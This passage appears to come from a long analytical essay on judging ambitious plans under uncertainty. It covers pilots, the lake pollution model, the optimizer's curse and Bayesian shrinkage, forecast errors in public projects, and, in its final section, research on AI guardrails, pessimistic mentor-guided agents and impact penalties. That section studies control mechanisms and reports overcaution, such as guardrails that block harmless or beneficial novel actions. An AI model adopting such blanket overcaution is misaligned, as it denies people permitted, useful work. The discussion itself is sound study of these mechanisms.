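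A misleading pilot can easily cancel the benefit of an option worth only 8 points. Suppose the pilot always gives the right answer in the bad futures but sometimes makes a good future look bad, so that the board wrongly stops the ambitious plan. The board then loses 145 points in future 1, 95 in future 2 or 30 in future 3. If this happens more than about one time in eighteen, the staged plan has a lower mean than simply going ahead. Wrongly approving the plan does much less harm. If the pilot is always right in the good futures, it could mislead the board into approving the plan in more than a third of the bad ones before the board would do better without a pilot.

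A board that pilots an ambitious plan should therefore be slow to stop it on weak evidence, at least when failure would be no worse than in this case. This reverses the usual burden of proof in drug trials. Otherwise, even with staging, the board could wrongly reject a good plan at the first checkpoint.

Pilots also take time. If the pilot uses up a tenth of the period in which the plan would have produced benefits, and the board follows the incremental plan meanwhile, the staged plan's mean falls to 95.6, below the 98 from adopting at once. Its largest regret rises from 5 to 19.5, almost as high as the ambitious plan's 20.

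### Plans that adjust to the lake

A staged plan can include regular checks, like the Californian water agency's every five years, instead of a single decision to continue or stop. These checks can make the plan much more robust. However, *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) shows with the lake example that making a plan more robust does not necessarily reduce what the plan gives up for robustness.

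They gave the town three kinds of plan. One fixed every year's pollution release in advance. Another used a rule to set the next ten years' releases based on the current state of the lake. The most flexible plan applied such a rule every year. For each kind, they used a search algorithm to look for the best plans in a single reference future and, separately, the most robust plans over 50 futures. They also tried a compromise, which searched five futures one at a time and pooled the results. Finally, they tested all the resulting plans in 10,000 futures and recorded the share in which each plan met set thresholds for pollution, income, reliability and stability.

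Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared plans on four objectives, so they summarised each set of plans by its hypervolume, a number that is larger when the plans offer better combinations of results.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fixed schedule | Ten-yearly rule | Yearly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of plans designed for the reference future | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.153 |
| Robustness of plans designed for 50 futures | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.190 |
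| Reference-future result of plans designed for that future | 0.283 | 0.348 | 0.361 |
| Reference-future result of plans designed for 50 futures | 0.053 | 0.250 | 0.237 |

The yearly rule was the most robust under either kind of search. But when the algorithm considered only the reference future, the ten-yearly rule was less robust than the fixed schedule, so a flexible plan may adjust badly if it was designed for only one future.

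Bartholomew and Kwakkel conclude that adaptive plans do not reduce the price of robustness. The adaptive plans did lose less in the reference future: designing for 50 futures lowered the result there by 81 per cent for the fixed schedule, 28 per cent for the ten-yearly rule and 34 per cent for the yearly one. But this pattern did not hold in the four more difficult futures tested for each kind of plan. In seven of the eight comparisons there, the robust adaptive plans lost 74 to 97 per cent relative to adaptive plans designed for those particular futures. The robust fixed schedule lost less in three of its four futures than in the reference one, and in the fourth it did better than the plans designed for that future.

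"No clear effect" is a reasonable summary, but the evidence is thin. The difficult futures were different for each kind of plan, so the results are not directly comparable. The robust searches also produced only 6 to 22 plans each, compared with 48 to 110 from the searches in the reference future, and a small set tends to have a smaller hypervolume. The experiment does show that an adaptive plan can still perform much worse than it could have in the future that actually occurs. A rule designed to cope with every kind of lake will be too cautious for a resilient one, even if it is adjusted to yearly measurements of the water.

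Bartholomew and Kwakkel found that the ten-yearly rule pushed the search towards cautious releases, because a town that cannot correct a mistake for ten years has to leave a wide safety margin. An institution that rarely reviews its plans should therefore expect its robust choices to be cautious. Reviewing them more often might allow more ambitious plans than relaxing the pass mark would.

### Steps that nobody can take back

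The lake's behaviour shows why a stopping rule can fail completely. The model updates the concentration of pollution, X, each year:

next year's X = X + town's release + natural inflow + X^q/(1 + X^q) − bX.

Here b is the rate at which the lake clears itself, and the fraction containing q is the pollution that the sediment returns to the water. In the reference future, q is 2 and b is 0.42. If the town stops all releases and natural inflow is negligible, the lake slowly recovers when X is below about 0.54, for example at 0.50. Above that level, for example at 0.60, the lake keeps getting worse because the sediment returns more pollution than the lake can clear.

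The town does not know b. If the true value is 0.30, the threshold is about 0.33. A town that assumed 0.42 and planned to stop at 0.40 would already be past the point of recovery when it stopped. Even perfect yearly measurements of the lake might not warn it in time, and it could find the threshold by experiment only by crossing it. The first step then needs nearly as much scrutiny as the whole plan.

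Delay causes a similar problem even when the damage is reversible in principle. A checkpoint helps only if the warning comes early enough for people to decide and act before the harm occurs. Bartholomew and Kwakkel point out that years can pass between a decision about infrastructure and its completion, and that budgets may prevent an agency from acting when it wants to. A five-year pilot gives little protection against side effects that appear after thirty years, and it may do harm if officials treat five years without visible problems as proof of safety.

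Many staged plans also lack arrangements for changing course. Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers and counted 18 that identified indicators to monitor and 13 that defined the values at which planners should act. The Dutch Delta Programme, which manages flood risk and water supply, is a better example because it has a legal basis, long-term funding and plans to review its progress every six years. Without such arrangements, a plan described as adaptive may include little more than an intention to reconsider it later.

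### Plans that work only at full scale

A pilot cannot show the benefits of some plans because those benefits depend on everyone taking part. Street and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who wants to build a house that resists bushfires. Few designers or builders know how to do it, the materials are hard to find, building codes obstruct the work, and insurers do not know what to charge. A determined owner may still build the house, but at great expense. If a government treated this house as a pilot, it would conclude that fire-resistant housing costs too much, even though much of the cost came from its being the only such house in the district.

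The same difficulty affects the technology subsidies in Robalino and Lempert's study. The case for them was strongest if prices fell as adoption spread, but a small trial would measure the price before it fell. Partial adoption has the same weakness, as the example of half a relocation showed. An unfavourable pilot is therefore weak evidence against a plan whose benefits appear only above a certain scale, though it is good evidence against one whose benefits grow in proportion to its size. When a plan needs scale to work, analysts may learn more from a model, or from a place that has already made the whole change.

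Small steps do not necessarily add up to a large one. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an argument by Termeer and others that small wins can together produce transformation. Street and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Wise and colleagues, think this happens only if someone designs the steps with the transformation in mind. Street and colleagues' view seems more plausible where each step also strengthens the old system. A higher sea wall, for instance, encourages people to build behind it, and every new house makes retreat more expensive.

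Waiting can also be irreversible. Planners for New Zealand's Hutt River had shown that flood protection could proceed in stages, but residents asked for the large change at once, with homes moved to make room for the river. The money was available then and might not have been later, and residents did not want to spend years unsure whether they would have to leave. An analysis that counted the value of keeping options open but ignored the chance of losing the funding would have favored the staged plan.

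## Why the largest promised benefits deserve the largest discount

Critics measure the loss from robustness screening by the benefits the rejected plans would have delivered, which can only be estimated. In the five-future example, the loss from choosing the incremental plan is real only if the ambitious plan would have delivered its promised mean of 98. Defenders of screening can reply that much of the lost benefit may never have existed. Because estimates contain errors, a board that picks the plan with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose benefits were overestimated.

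### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine three plans that are all truly worth zero. Analysts make an unbiased estimate of each plan's value, with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The highest of the three estimates is still too high by 0.85σ on average, because the plans are worth the same and the highest estimate is therefore the one with the highest error. This average overestimate grows with the number of plans.

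| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |

These figures are for plans of equal merit with independent errors. When the plans differ in merit, the best-looking one is more often the best, and its estimate is less inflated. For three plans, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation puts the overestimate at 0.54σ if the plans' true values are one σ apart and 0.21σ if they are two σ apart. The original paper gave 0.22σ and 0.05σ, which made the overestimate seem to shrink much faster than it does.

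If all the plans are equally good, picking the most overrated one does no harm beyond the disappointment. It does harm when an inflated estimate leads a board to give up something better, which is most likely when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 plans, none of which would improve on the status quo. Of these, 990 are incremental, with an estimation error of 5 points, and ten are ambitious, with an error of 60. The best-looking incremental plan will have an estimated gain of about 16 points and the best-looking ambitious one about 92, so an ambitious plan will rank first even though there are only ten of them.

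Generating thousands of drafts therefore makes the problem worse, but the number of drafts matters less than one might expect, since going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.7σ. Revision may matter more. A system that rewrites its drafts to raise the critics' scores will keep every change that raises a score, including changes that the critics merely overrate.

### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what people knew about such plans beforehand. Let V be the estimated gain over the status quo, and σ the standard deviation of its error. Suppose that true gains among plans of this kind average zero and have a standard deviation of τ, and that both the gains and the errors follow normal distributions. Bayes' rule then gives the average of the prior expectation (zero) and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

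corrected gain = (0/τ² + V/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = V × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) is close to 1 when the error is small compared with the real differences between plans, and close to 0 when the error is much larger.

| Plan | Estimated gain | Error (σ) | Spread of true gains (τ) | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
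| Ambitious | 100 | 60 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Ambitious | 100 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

With τ, the spread of true gains, at 10 for both plans, the ambitious plan's estimated gain is ten times the incremental plan's, but its corrected gain is only a third as large. If true gains among ambitious plans have a spread of 30, the ambitious plan keeps a fifth of its estimated gain and wins comfortably. The ranking changes when τ for ambitious plans is between 17 and 18. The result therefore depends on how common very good plans are, and two reasonable people could easily disagree about τ by more than 1.

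If the prior is right, the corrected estimates are right on average, even for the top-ranked plan, so the board does not need to adjust further for the number of plans it compared. When all the plans have the same σ and τ, the correction shrinks their estimates by the same factor and does not change their ranking. A large promised benefit that rests on good measurements deserves little discount, and the correction puts an ambitious plan at a disadvantage only if its estimate is less precise, relative to the real differences among such plans, than the estimates for its rivals.

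### What large projects promised and delivered

The obvious way to choose a discount is to check how accurate earlier forecasts were. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, including dams, railways, roads and bridges. On average, railways cost 40 per cent more than planned and carried 34 per cent fewer passengers than forecast. Together, these errors overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by about 110 per cent. Across the eight types of investment, the overstatement ranged from roughly 50 to 200 per cent.

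Flyvbjerg and Bester also tested the idea that a few great successes make up for the failures, as they may for investors in start-up companies. Denmark's Great Belt bridge was one such success, costing 45 per cent more than planned but bringing 90 per cent more benefits. In 80 per cent of cases, however, extra benefits did not cover the extra cost, and the net losses in these cases outweighed the net gains in the rest.

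They blame optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. But they acknowledge that honest forecasts would produce some of the same pattern if governments build only projects with favorable forecasts, which is the optimizer's curse. They cannot separate the causes with their data because unbuilt projects have no final costs to compare with their forecasts. A board deciding how far to trust a forecast needs to know the size of the error more than its cause.

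The overstatement is also moderate. At 50 to 200 per cent, it calls for dividing the promised ratio of benefits to costs by 1.5 to 3, whereas the shrinkage example with τ at 10 divided the ambitious plan's gain by 37. A railway with forecast benefits of two and a half times its costs would still be worth building after the average correction. Benefits averaged 94 per cent of the forecast, so most of the error was in the costs. This evidence supports scepticism about large projects but is far too weak to dismiss nearly everything they promise. However, engineers have long experience with roads and bridges, and forecasts for a plan without precedent are probably worse.

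### The dispute over the hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating difficulties can be a good thing. One of his cases was a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where 85 per cent of the bamboo supply flowered and died soon after the mill opened. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other regions and looked for faster-growing species, and the mill survived. Hirschman thought that planners who had foreseen the trouble would never have built it. He argued that people underestimate their own ingenuity about as much as they underestimate difficulties, so the two errors offset each other, and he called this the hiding hand. If he was right, a good stress test could do harm, because planners would see the problem but not the solution they would later invent.

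Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea on the same 2,062 projects in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016). He reasoned that if Hirschman were right, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do, but this was not true for any of the eight project types. Flyvbjerg also points out that Hirschman had studied only 11 projects and admitted in private that he wanted to emphasise unexpected successes.

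Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, calls this test a straw man because it leaves out unintended effects and the costs and benefits over a project's full life. In Ika's sample of 161 projects financed by the World Bank, the hiding hand was the more common pattern. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, calculated the net value of 43 dams before and after construction. Costs rose but benefits rose even more in 33 per cent of them, while unforeseen difficulties sank the project's value in 21 per cent. The first group gained 11.3 billion dollars, more than enough to cover the 2.3 billion lost by the second.

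Much of the disagreement comes from measurement. Flyvbjerg counts construction costs and first-year use, which undervalues projects that take years to attract users. The study of dams counts more of what matters, but it covers one kind of project and one lender, and leaves out dams with incomplete records. All the projects on both sides had also passed some form of appraisal. Even if the dams did well, the World Bank had already screened them, so their results are a weak argument for screening less.

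### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) offers a closer comparison to AI-written plans than large public works do. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19, and each researcher was randomly assigned one on a topic they preferred. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results in short papers. Expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other experts had given the ideas alone.

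| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures beforehand and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure, but with only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The results show that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

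The scores for the bare ideas also predicted individual results poorly. Most correlated only weakly with the later scores, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Reviewers' comments suggest this is because, before the experiments, they often judged an idea on the assumption that it would work. The researchers also replaced the human evaluations proposed in six of the AI ideas with cheaper automatic scoring, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. Grant reviewers tend to mark novel proposals down, but the reviewers here overrated a set of ideas that they found unusually novel.

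The optimizer's curse probably explains only part of this gap. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system selected its ideas heavily, writing 4,000 first drafts per topic, removing duplicates and ranking the rest in a tournament. If its ranking favoured ideas that merely sound good, and human reviewers share that taste, the reviewers' scores would be inflated too. But nobody picked the ideas for execution by their review scores, so the fall in those scores can't come directly from selecting the highest. The reviewers may simply have been too generous to fluent proposals. The system also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which far stronger models have since replaced, and its ideas covered one narrow kind of research, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems. The warning about judging a plan by reading it seems more likely to hold.

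### Karnofsky's two arguments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has made well-known arguments for both heavy discounts and bold bets. He argued for discounts in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), which compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. A beer-rating site formalises this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars, to each product's real ones. By that formula, the new restaurant would get 3.97 and the old one 4.70. Choosing ten is a judgement about how much evidence it takes to overcome the average. Karnofsky believes the site once used a higher number, and that lowering it moved many lesser-known beers to the top.

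He then considers claims so rough that the error is as large as the claim. If someone promises a gain of X, with an error of X, and true gains have a spread of 1, the correction gives

X × 1/(1 + X²) = X/(X² + 1).

A promise of 1 is worth 0.5, a promise of 10 about 0.1, and a promise of 100 about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, promising more makes a proposal worth less. Karnofsky uses this result against the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit must outweigh everything else. The result depends on the error growing in proportion to the promise. If the error stayed fixed, a larger promise would always be worth more.

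He also criticises people who multiply an optimistic figure by 10 or 20 per cent and consider themselves cautious, since the right discount depends on how weak the estimate is and how far it lies from ordinary experience. He thinks donors who took estimates at face value would reward charities for publishing large numbers and hiding the details. A planning board that accepted estimates this way would create the same incentive.

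In the comments below the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but disputed the shape of the prior. A normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. With τ at 10, only about one plan in 3.5 million would bring a gain of 50 or more. Ord wrote that the distribution is quite different in some cases, including those where Karnofsky's formula has its most striking effect.

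The shape of the distribution of true gains can decide which plan ranks higher in the earlier example. Suppose most ambitious plans have true gains with a spread of 10, but a few are exceptional, with a spread of 100 in either direction. If 1 per cent are exceptional, the plan with a promised gain of 100 has a corrected gain of 3.7, still below the incremental plan's 8. If 10 per cent are exceptional, its corrected gain is 12, and it ranks higher. The ranking changes when about 5.5 per cent of ambitious plans are exceptional, and no board could estimate that percentage with much confidence.

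Statisticians who study online experiments have met the same problem. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes a result that a firm with a limited number of users should divide them among many small, imprecise tests if very good ideas are common enough, but put them all into one test if such ideas are rare and it has few users. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections for overrating winners and found that none was always best. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options truly differed a lot.

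In his second argument, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016, Karnofsky argues for what he calls hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. It would value a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths the same as the certainty of preventing 500. Karnofsky's main evidence is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill. He concludes that a funder looking for such successes should avoid any principle that would "systematically discourage the biggest hits imaginable", including a demand for strong evidence.

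The two essays conflict less than they seem to. Both aim for the highest expected benefit, and the formula is consistent with both. The 2011 essay assumes that very good opportunities are rare and that estimates of them are poor. The 2016 essay assumes that philanthropy has a few enormous successes, and it advises funders to learn a field deeply, which should make their estimates more accurate. The 2016 essay's weak point is its list of successes, since Karnofsky admits that survivorship bias may affect it and that nobody knows how many failures there were for each success. He answers that he did not draw his examples from a huge number of candidates, but this only slightly reduces the problem.

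The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since become somewhat more cautious. Its current statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the approach but says the funder suspects its models are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and gives this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk options. The funder also wants the worst case to be acceptable.

Hits-based giving also depends on making many bets. Suppose a grant costs 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of returning 40. A test that requires each grant to pay for itself in most futures would reject every such grant. But if a funder makes 100 of them and their results are independent, the whole set has an 88 per cent chance of paying for itself. A government with one electricity system to rebuild can't use this argument.

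### How well a robustness test does the same job

A robustness test and the Bayesian correction both mark down plans with uncertain benefits, so a test might serve as a rough substitute when nobody can agree on a prior, but it applies the right discount only if someone set it with the right τ in mind. A simple test scores each plan by its estimate minus a multiple of σ. With a multiple of 1, the ambitious plan scores 40 and the incremental plan 5. With a multiple of 2, they score −20 and 0. The ranking changes at a multiple of about 1.6. The score doesn't depend on τ, so whichever multiple the board picks, it will get the same answer whether very good plans are rare or common.

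A more basic difference is that most robustness tests measure how much a plan's outcomes vary between futures, while the correction depends on how wrong the estimate may be. If everyone is sure that the grant has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, its expected value needs no discount. But the grant does nothing in 90 per cent of futures, so it would fail almost any such test. Another plan may do well in every simulated future because the model behind all of them overstates its benefits, and that plan would pass easily but still deserve a heavy discount.

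The optimizer's curse can also inflate robustness scores. Suppose 1,000 plans would each succeed in 80 per cent of all possible futures, and analysts test each plan on its own random sample of 200. The best will appear to succeed in about 89 per cent, and around 40 plans will pass a mark of 85 per cent by luck. Most of these would fail if analysts tested them again on fresh futures.

Methods that aim to limit disappointment do better than a pass mark alone. *Distributionally robust* optimisation chooses the decision that does best under the least favourable probability distribution from a set reasonably consistent with the data. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) concludes that this approach is optimal for limiting the chance that a decision does worse than predicted. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) finds that the approach outperforms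 classical methods but still disappoints on average. The disappointment shrank substantially when the set of distributions could vary with the decision, which agrees with the shrinkage formula, where each plan's discount depends on its own error.

Unlike the correction, a pass mark gives planners little reason to exaggerate results above the mark, because those results earn no extra credit. Maximin also ignores a plan's best outcomes, but minimax regret offers no such protection against exaggeration. In the five-future example, if the ambitious plan's true result in each of the first three futures were 60, instead of the promised 200, 150 and 90, the incremental plan would have the smaller regret, 5 against 20. The rules most favorable to ambitious plans are also the most easily misled by inflated promises, so a board that switches from maximin to minimax regret has more reason to correct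 the estimates first.

Where records of similar projects exist, boards can generally discount promised benefits more precisely with reference class forecasting than with a robustness test. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend this method, and Britain and Denmark have made it mandatory in public investment. Analysts use the errors in past forecasts for the same kind of project to adjust the new forecast, so they discount a railway more than a road. This correction is hardest to make for transformative plans, which often have no comparable predecessors. A robustness test may be the best discount available for those plans, but its severity will depend more on where the board set the pass mark than on what the board knows about the plan.

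## What cautious guardrails do to the actions of AI agents

A guardrail is a check that blocks an AI system's proposed action when the action's estimated chance of harm exceeds a limit. Guardrail experiments are the closest AI research has come to measuring what a robustness test does to ambitious plans, but they cover only single actions, in small simulated worlds or in routine work such as coding. Nobody seems to have run a robustness test on open-ended plans written by AI systems.

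### Checking an action against every plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed a guardrail for cases where several theories fit the data but imply different chances of harm. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee goes by the member who expects the most harm, its estimate can't be too low, whereas a vote will miss a danger that only the right member and a few others can see.

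A large committee will probably include someone who thinks almost everything is dangerous, so the guardrail consults only theories that remain plausible. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data, P₁ being the highest, and keeps the nth theory if

Pₙ ≥ α × (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ).

It then blocks an action if the chance of harm is above the limit under any remaining theory. The parameter α (unrelated to Hurwicz's α) lies between 0 and 1. At 1, only the most probable theory stays in the set, apart from ties, and more theories stay as α falls towards 0.

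In the invented example below, the limit on the chance of harm is 5 per cent.

| Theory | Probability | Pₙ divided by the running total | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.33 | 2% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.17 | 2% |
| 4 | 7% | 0.07 | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.03 | 60% |

With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and allows the action. With α at 0.01, it keeps all five and blocks the action because of theory 5, which has a probability of only 3 per cent. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 3.2 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action.

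### What the harm bound guarantees

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is never below the true chance of harm, at any step or for any action. This holds when α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability.

The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value as data arrive is at most δ. If it stays above that level, it is also above α. The running total can't exceed 1, so the true theory passes the test and stays in the set. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

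The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start with a probability above zero, that the system can calculate the probabilities exactly, and that someone has specified what counts as harm. These assumptions hold in a small simulation but would be very hard to satisfy for a plan to rebuild a city's water supply.

The guarantee also limits how far the estimate can be too low, but not how far it can be too high. A guardrail that put the chance of harm at 100 per cent for every action would satisfy the guarantee.

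### The exploding machine

The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever has a random subset of ten possible features, and the agent can see which ones it has. Only some features earn rewards, and the agent has to learn which. A lever's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible combinations of rewarded features, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally probable theories.

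The agent can pull up to 25 levers in an episode, and it tends to choose those it expects to give high rewards. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best lever in a typical episode, so pulling a lever with that average reward causes an explosion half the time. Bengio and colleagues linked harm to high reward to imitate cases where the user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

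Each guardrail was tested over 10,000 episodes. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Raising α increased the reward up to a point, but at a harm limit of 10 per cent the highest values began to reduce it because so many episodes ended early. With α in the middle, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average chance of harm, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both.

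Only cautious settings carry a guarantee. With 1,024 equally probable theories, 95 per cent confidence requires α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In the simulation, the guardrail overestimated the danger much more often than the theorem required, but with a large α it did so mainly for the safer actions. It usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

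Limiting the risk of each action also allows a lot of risk to build up over an episode. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let through many explosions at the 10 per cent limit, since 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one. Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 10 per cent would require a limit of about 0.4 per cent per action. A plan with many steps would need a very strict limit on each step, and stricter limits would block more harmless steps.

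### What the machine shows about ambitious plans

With α near zero, the guardrail blocked poor levers as well as good ones, so it was too cautious in general. The experiment doesn't show that such a guardrail would reject an ambitious plan whose benefits come without a matching danger, because the best levers are also the most dangerous and blocking them is often right.

Refusal also has little downside in this test, because an agent with no permitted action stops and keeps what it has earned. A city that rejects every flood plan, however, still faces floods. A fairer test for ambitious plans would include some harm from doing nothing.

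The guardrail applies the same limit on the chance of harm regardless of the size of the benefit. An action with a 6 per cent chance of harm fails a 5 per cent limit whether it would cure a disease or tidy a folder. This partly helps ambitious plans, because very good outcomes don't count against them as they do under the signal-to-noise rule. An ambitious plan could pass easily if its worst outcome is disappointing but not harmful.

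Novelty is probably the greater obstacle. Theories that agree about familiar actions can disagree about an action unlike anything in the data, and the guardrail blocks the action if even one plausible theory predicts harm. The agent could settle the disagreement by trying the action, but the guardrail prevents that. The school district that followed maximin had the same problem. The levers share features, so the agent can learn about a dangerous lever by pulling a safe one, but a plan to change a whole system may have no safe equivalent to learn from.

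Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit even a very large set of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* also lists overcaution first.

### Pessimistic agents that ask a mentor

The remedy that Bengio and colleagues suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already worked out a theory of such an agent. The agent takes its most probable models of the world until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief, for example 95 per cent. It then chooses

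the policy π with the highest value of min V(π, ν), taken over those models ν,

where a policy is a rule for acting in any situation and V(π, ν) is the discounted future reward that π would earn if model ν were true. This is maximin, restricted to plausible models.

Such an agent would seldom try anything new on its own, so before each action it decides whether to let the mentor act. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would get. The agent defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero.

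Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that it asks for help less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The probability of this is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the starting probability of a particular doomsday model. This model matches the real world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. No observation can count against it before the event, so it stays in the plausible set and the agent expects to gain nothing by causing the event. If w is one in a thousand, the agent needs a β of at least 0.99999 to be 99 per cent sure of respecting precedent.

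The theorem is attractive for safety because designers do not have to list the disasters they want to avoid. But the proof applies equally to good events, so the agent would also avoid being the first to cure a disease. One of the paper's corollaries is titled "Change is useless". Anything unprecedented has to come from the mentor. Once the mentor has caused such an event and rewards have continued, that refutes the doomsday model, and the agent can consider doing the same.

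The agent can still improve on its mentor in small ways. In one of the paper's examples, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. The agent would therefore be useful for incremental plans, but would attempt an ambitious one only after a mentor had done so.

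These results apply to an idealised agent. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for powerful agents, and they prove that the agent eventually matches the mentor but do not show how soon. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experimental finding that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

An agent seems to need some outside help when mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the agent can't tell in advance which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to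 cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. Its agent approaches the mentor's performance while asking the mentor for help less and less often, provided that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If a situation takes two numbers to describe, halving the guaranteed limit on the agent's average shortfall takes roughly 64 times as many steps, and if it takes ten numbers, about 4 million times as many.

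Regret in this work measures how far the agent falls short of its mentor, not of the best possible policy. An agent with a timid mentor can therefore have no regret while missing every large opportunity, just as the incremental plan had none when nobody had proposed the ambitious one. The 2025 paper describes a more encouraging 2019 result by Kosoy. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can eventually earn close to the best possible reward. Kosoy assumes a limited number of hypotheses and situations, and the agent needs many chances to learn, whereas a city decides only once whether to move.

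### Penalties for changing the world

Another way to make agents cautious is to reduce their reward when they change their environment too much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) originally justified this on the grounds that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This argument is sensible for a cleaning robot but weaker against an ambitious plan, because someone has chosen the plan for its benefits and may have proposed it because present conditions are bad.

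Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. They give the agent its main task and a set of side goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for side goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

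adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for the main task and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from that point on. If it instead compared the world with one in which it had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away to reduce its penalty.

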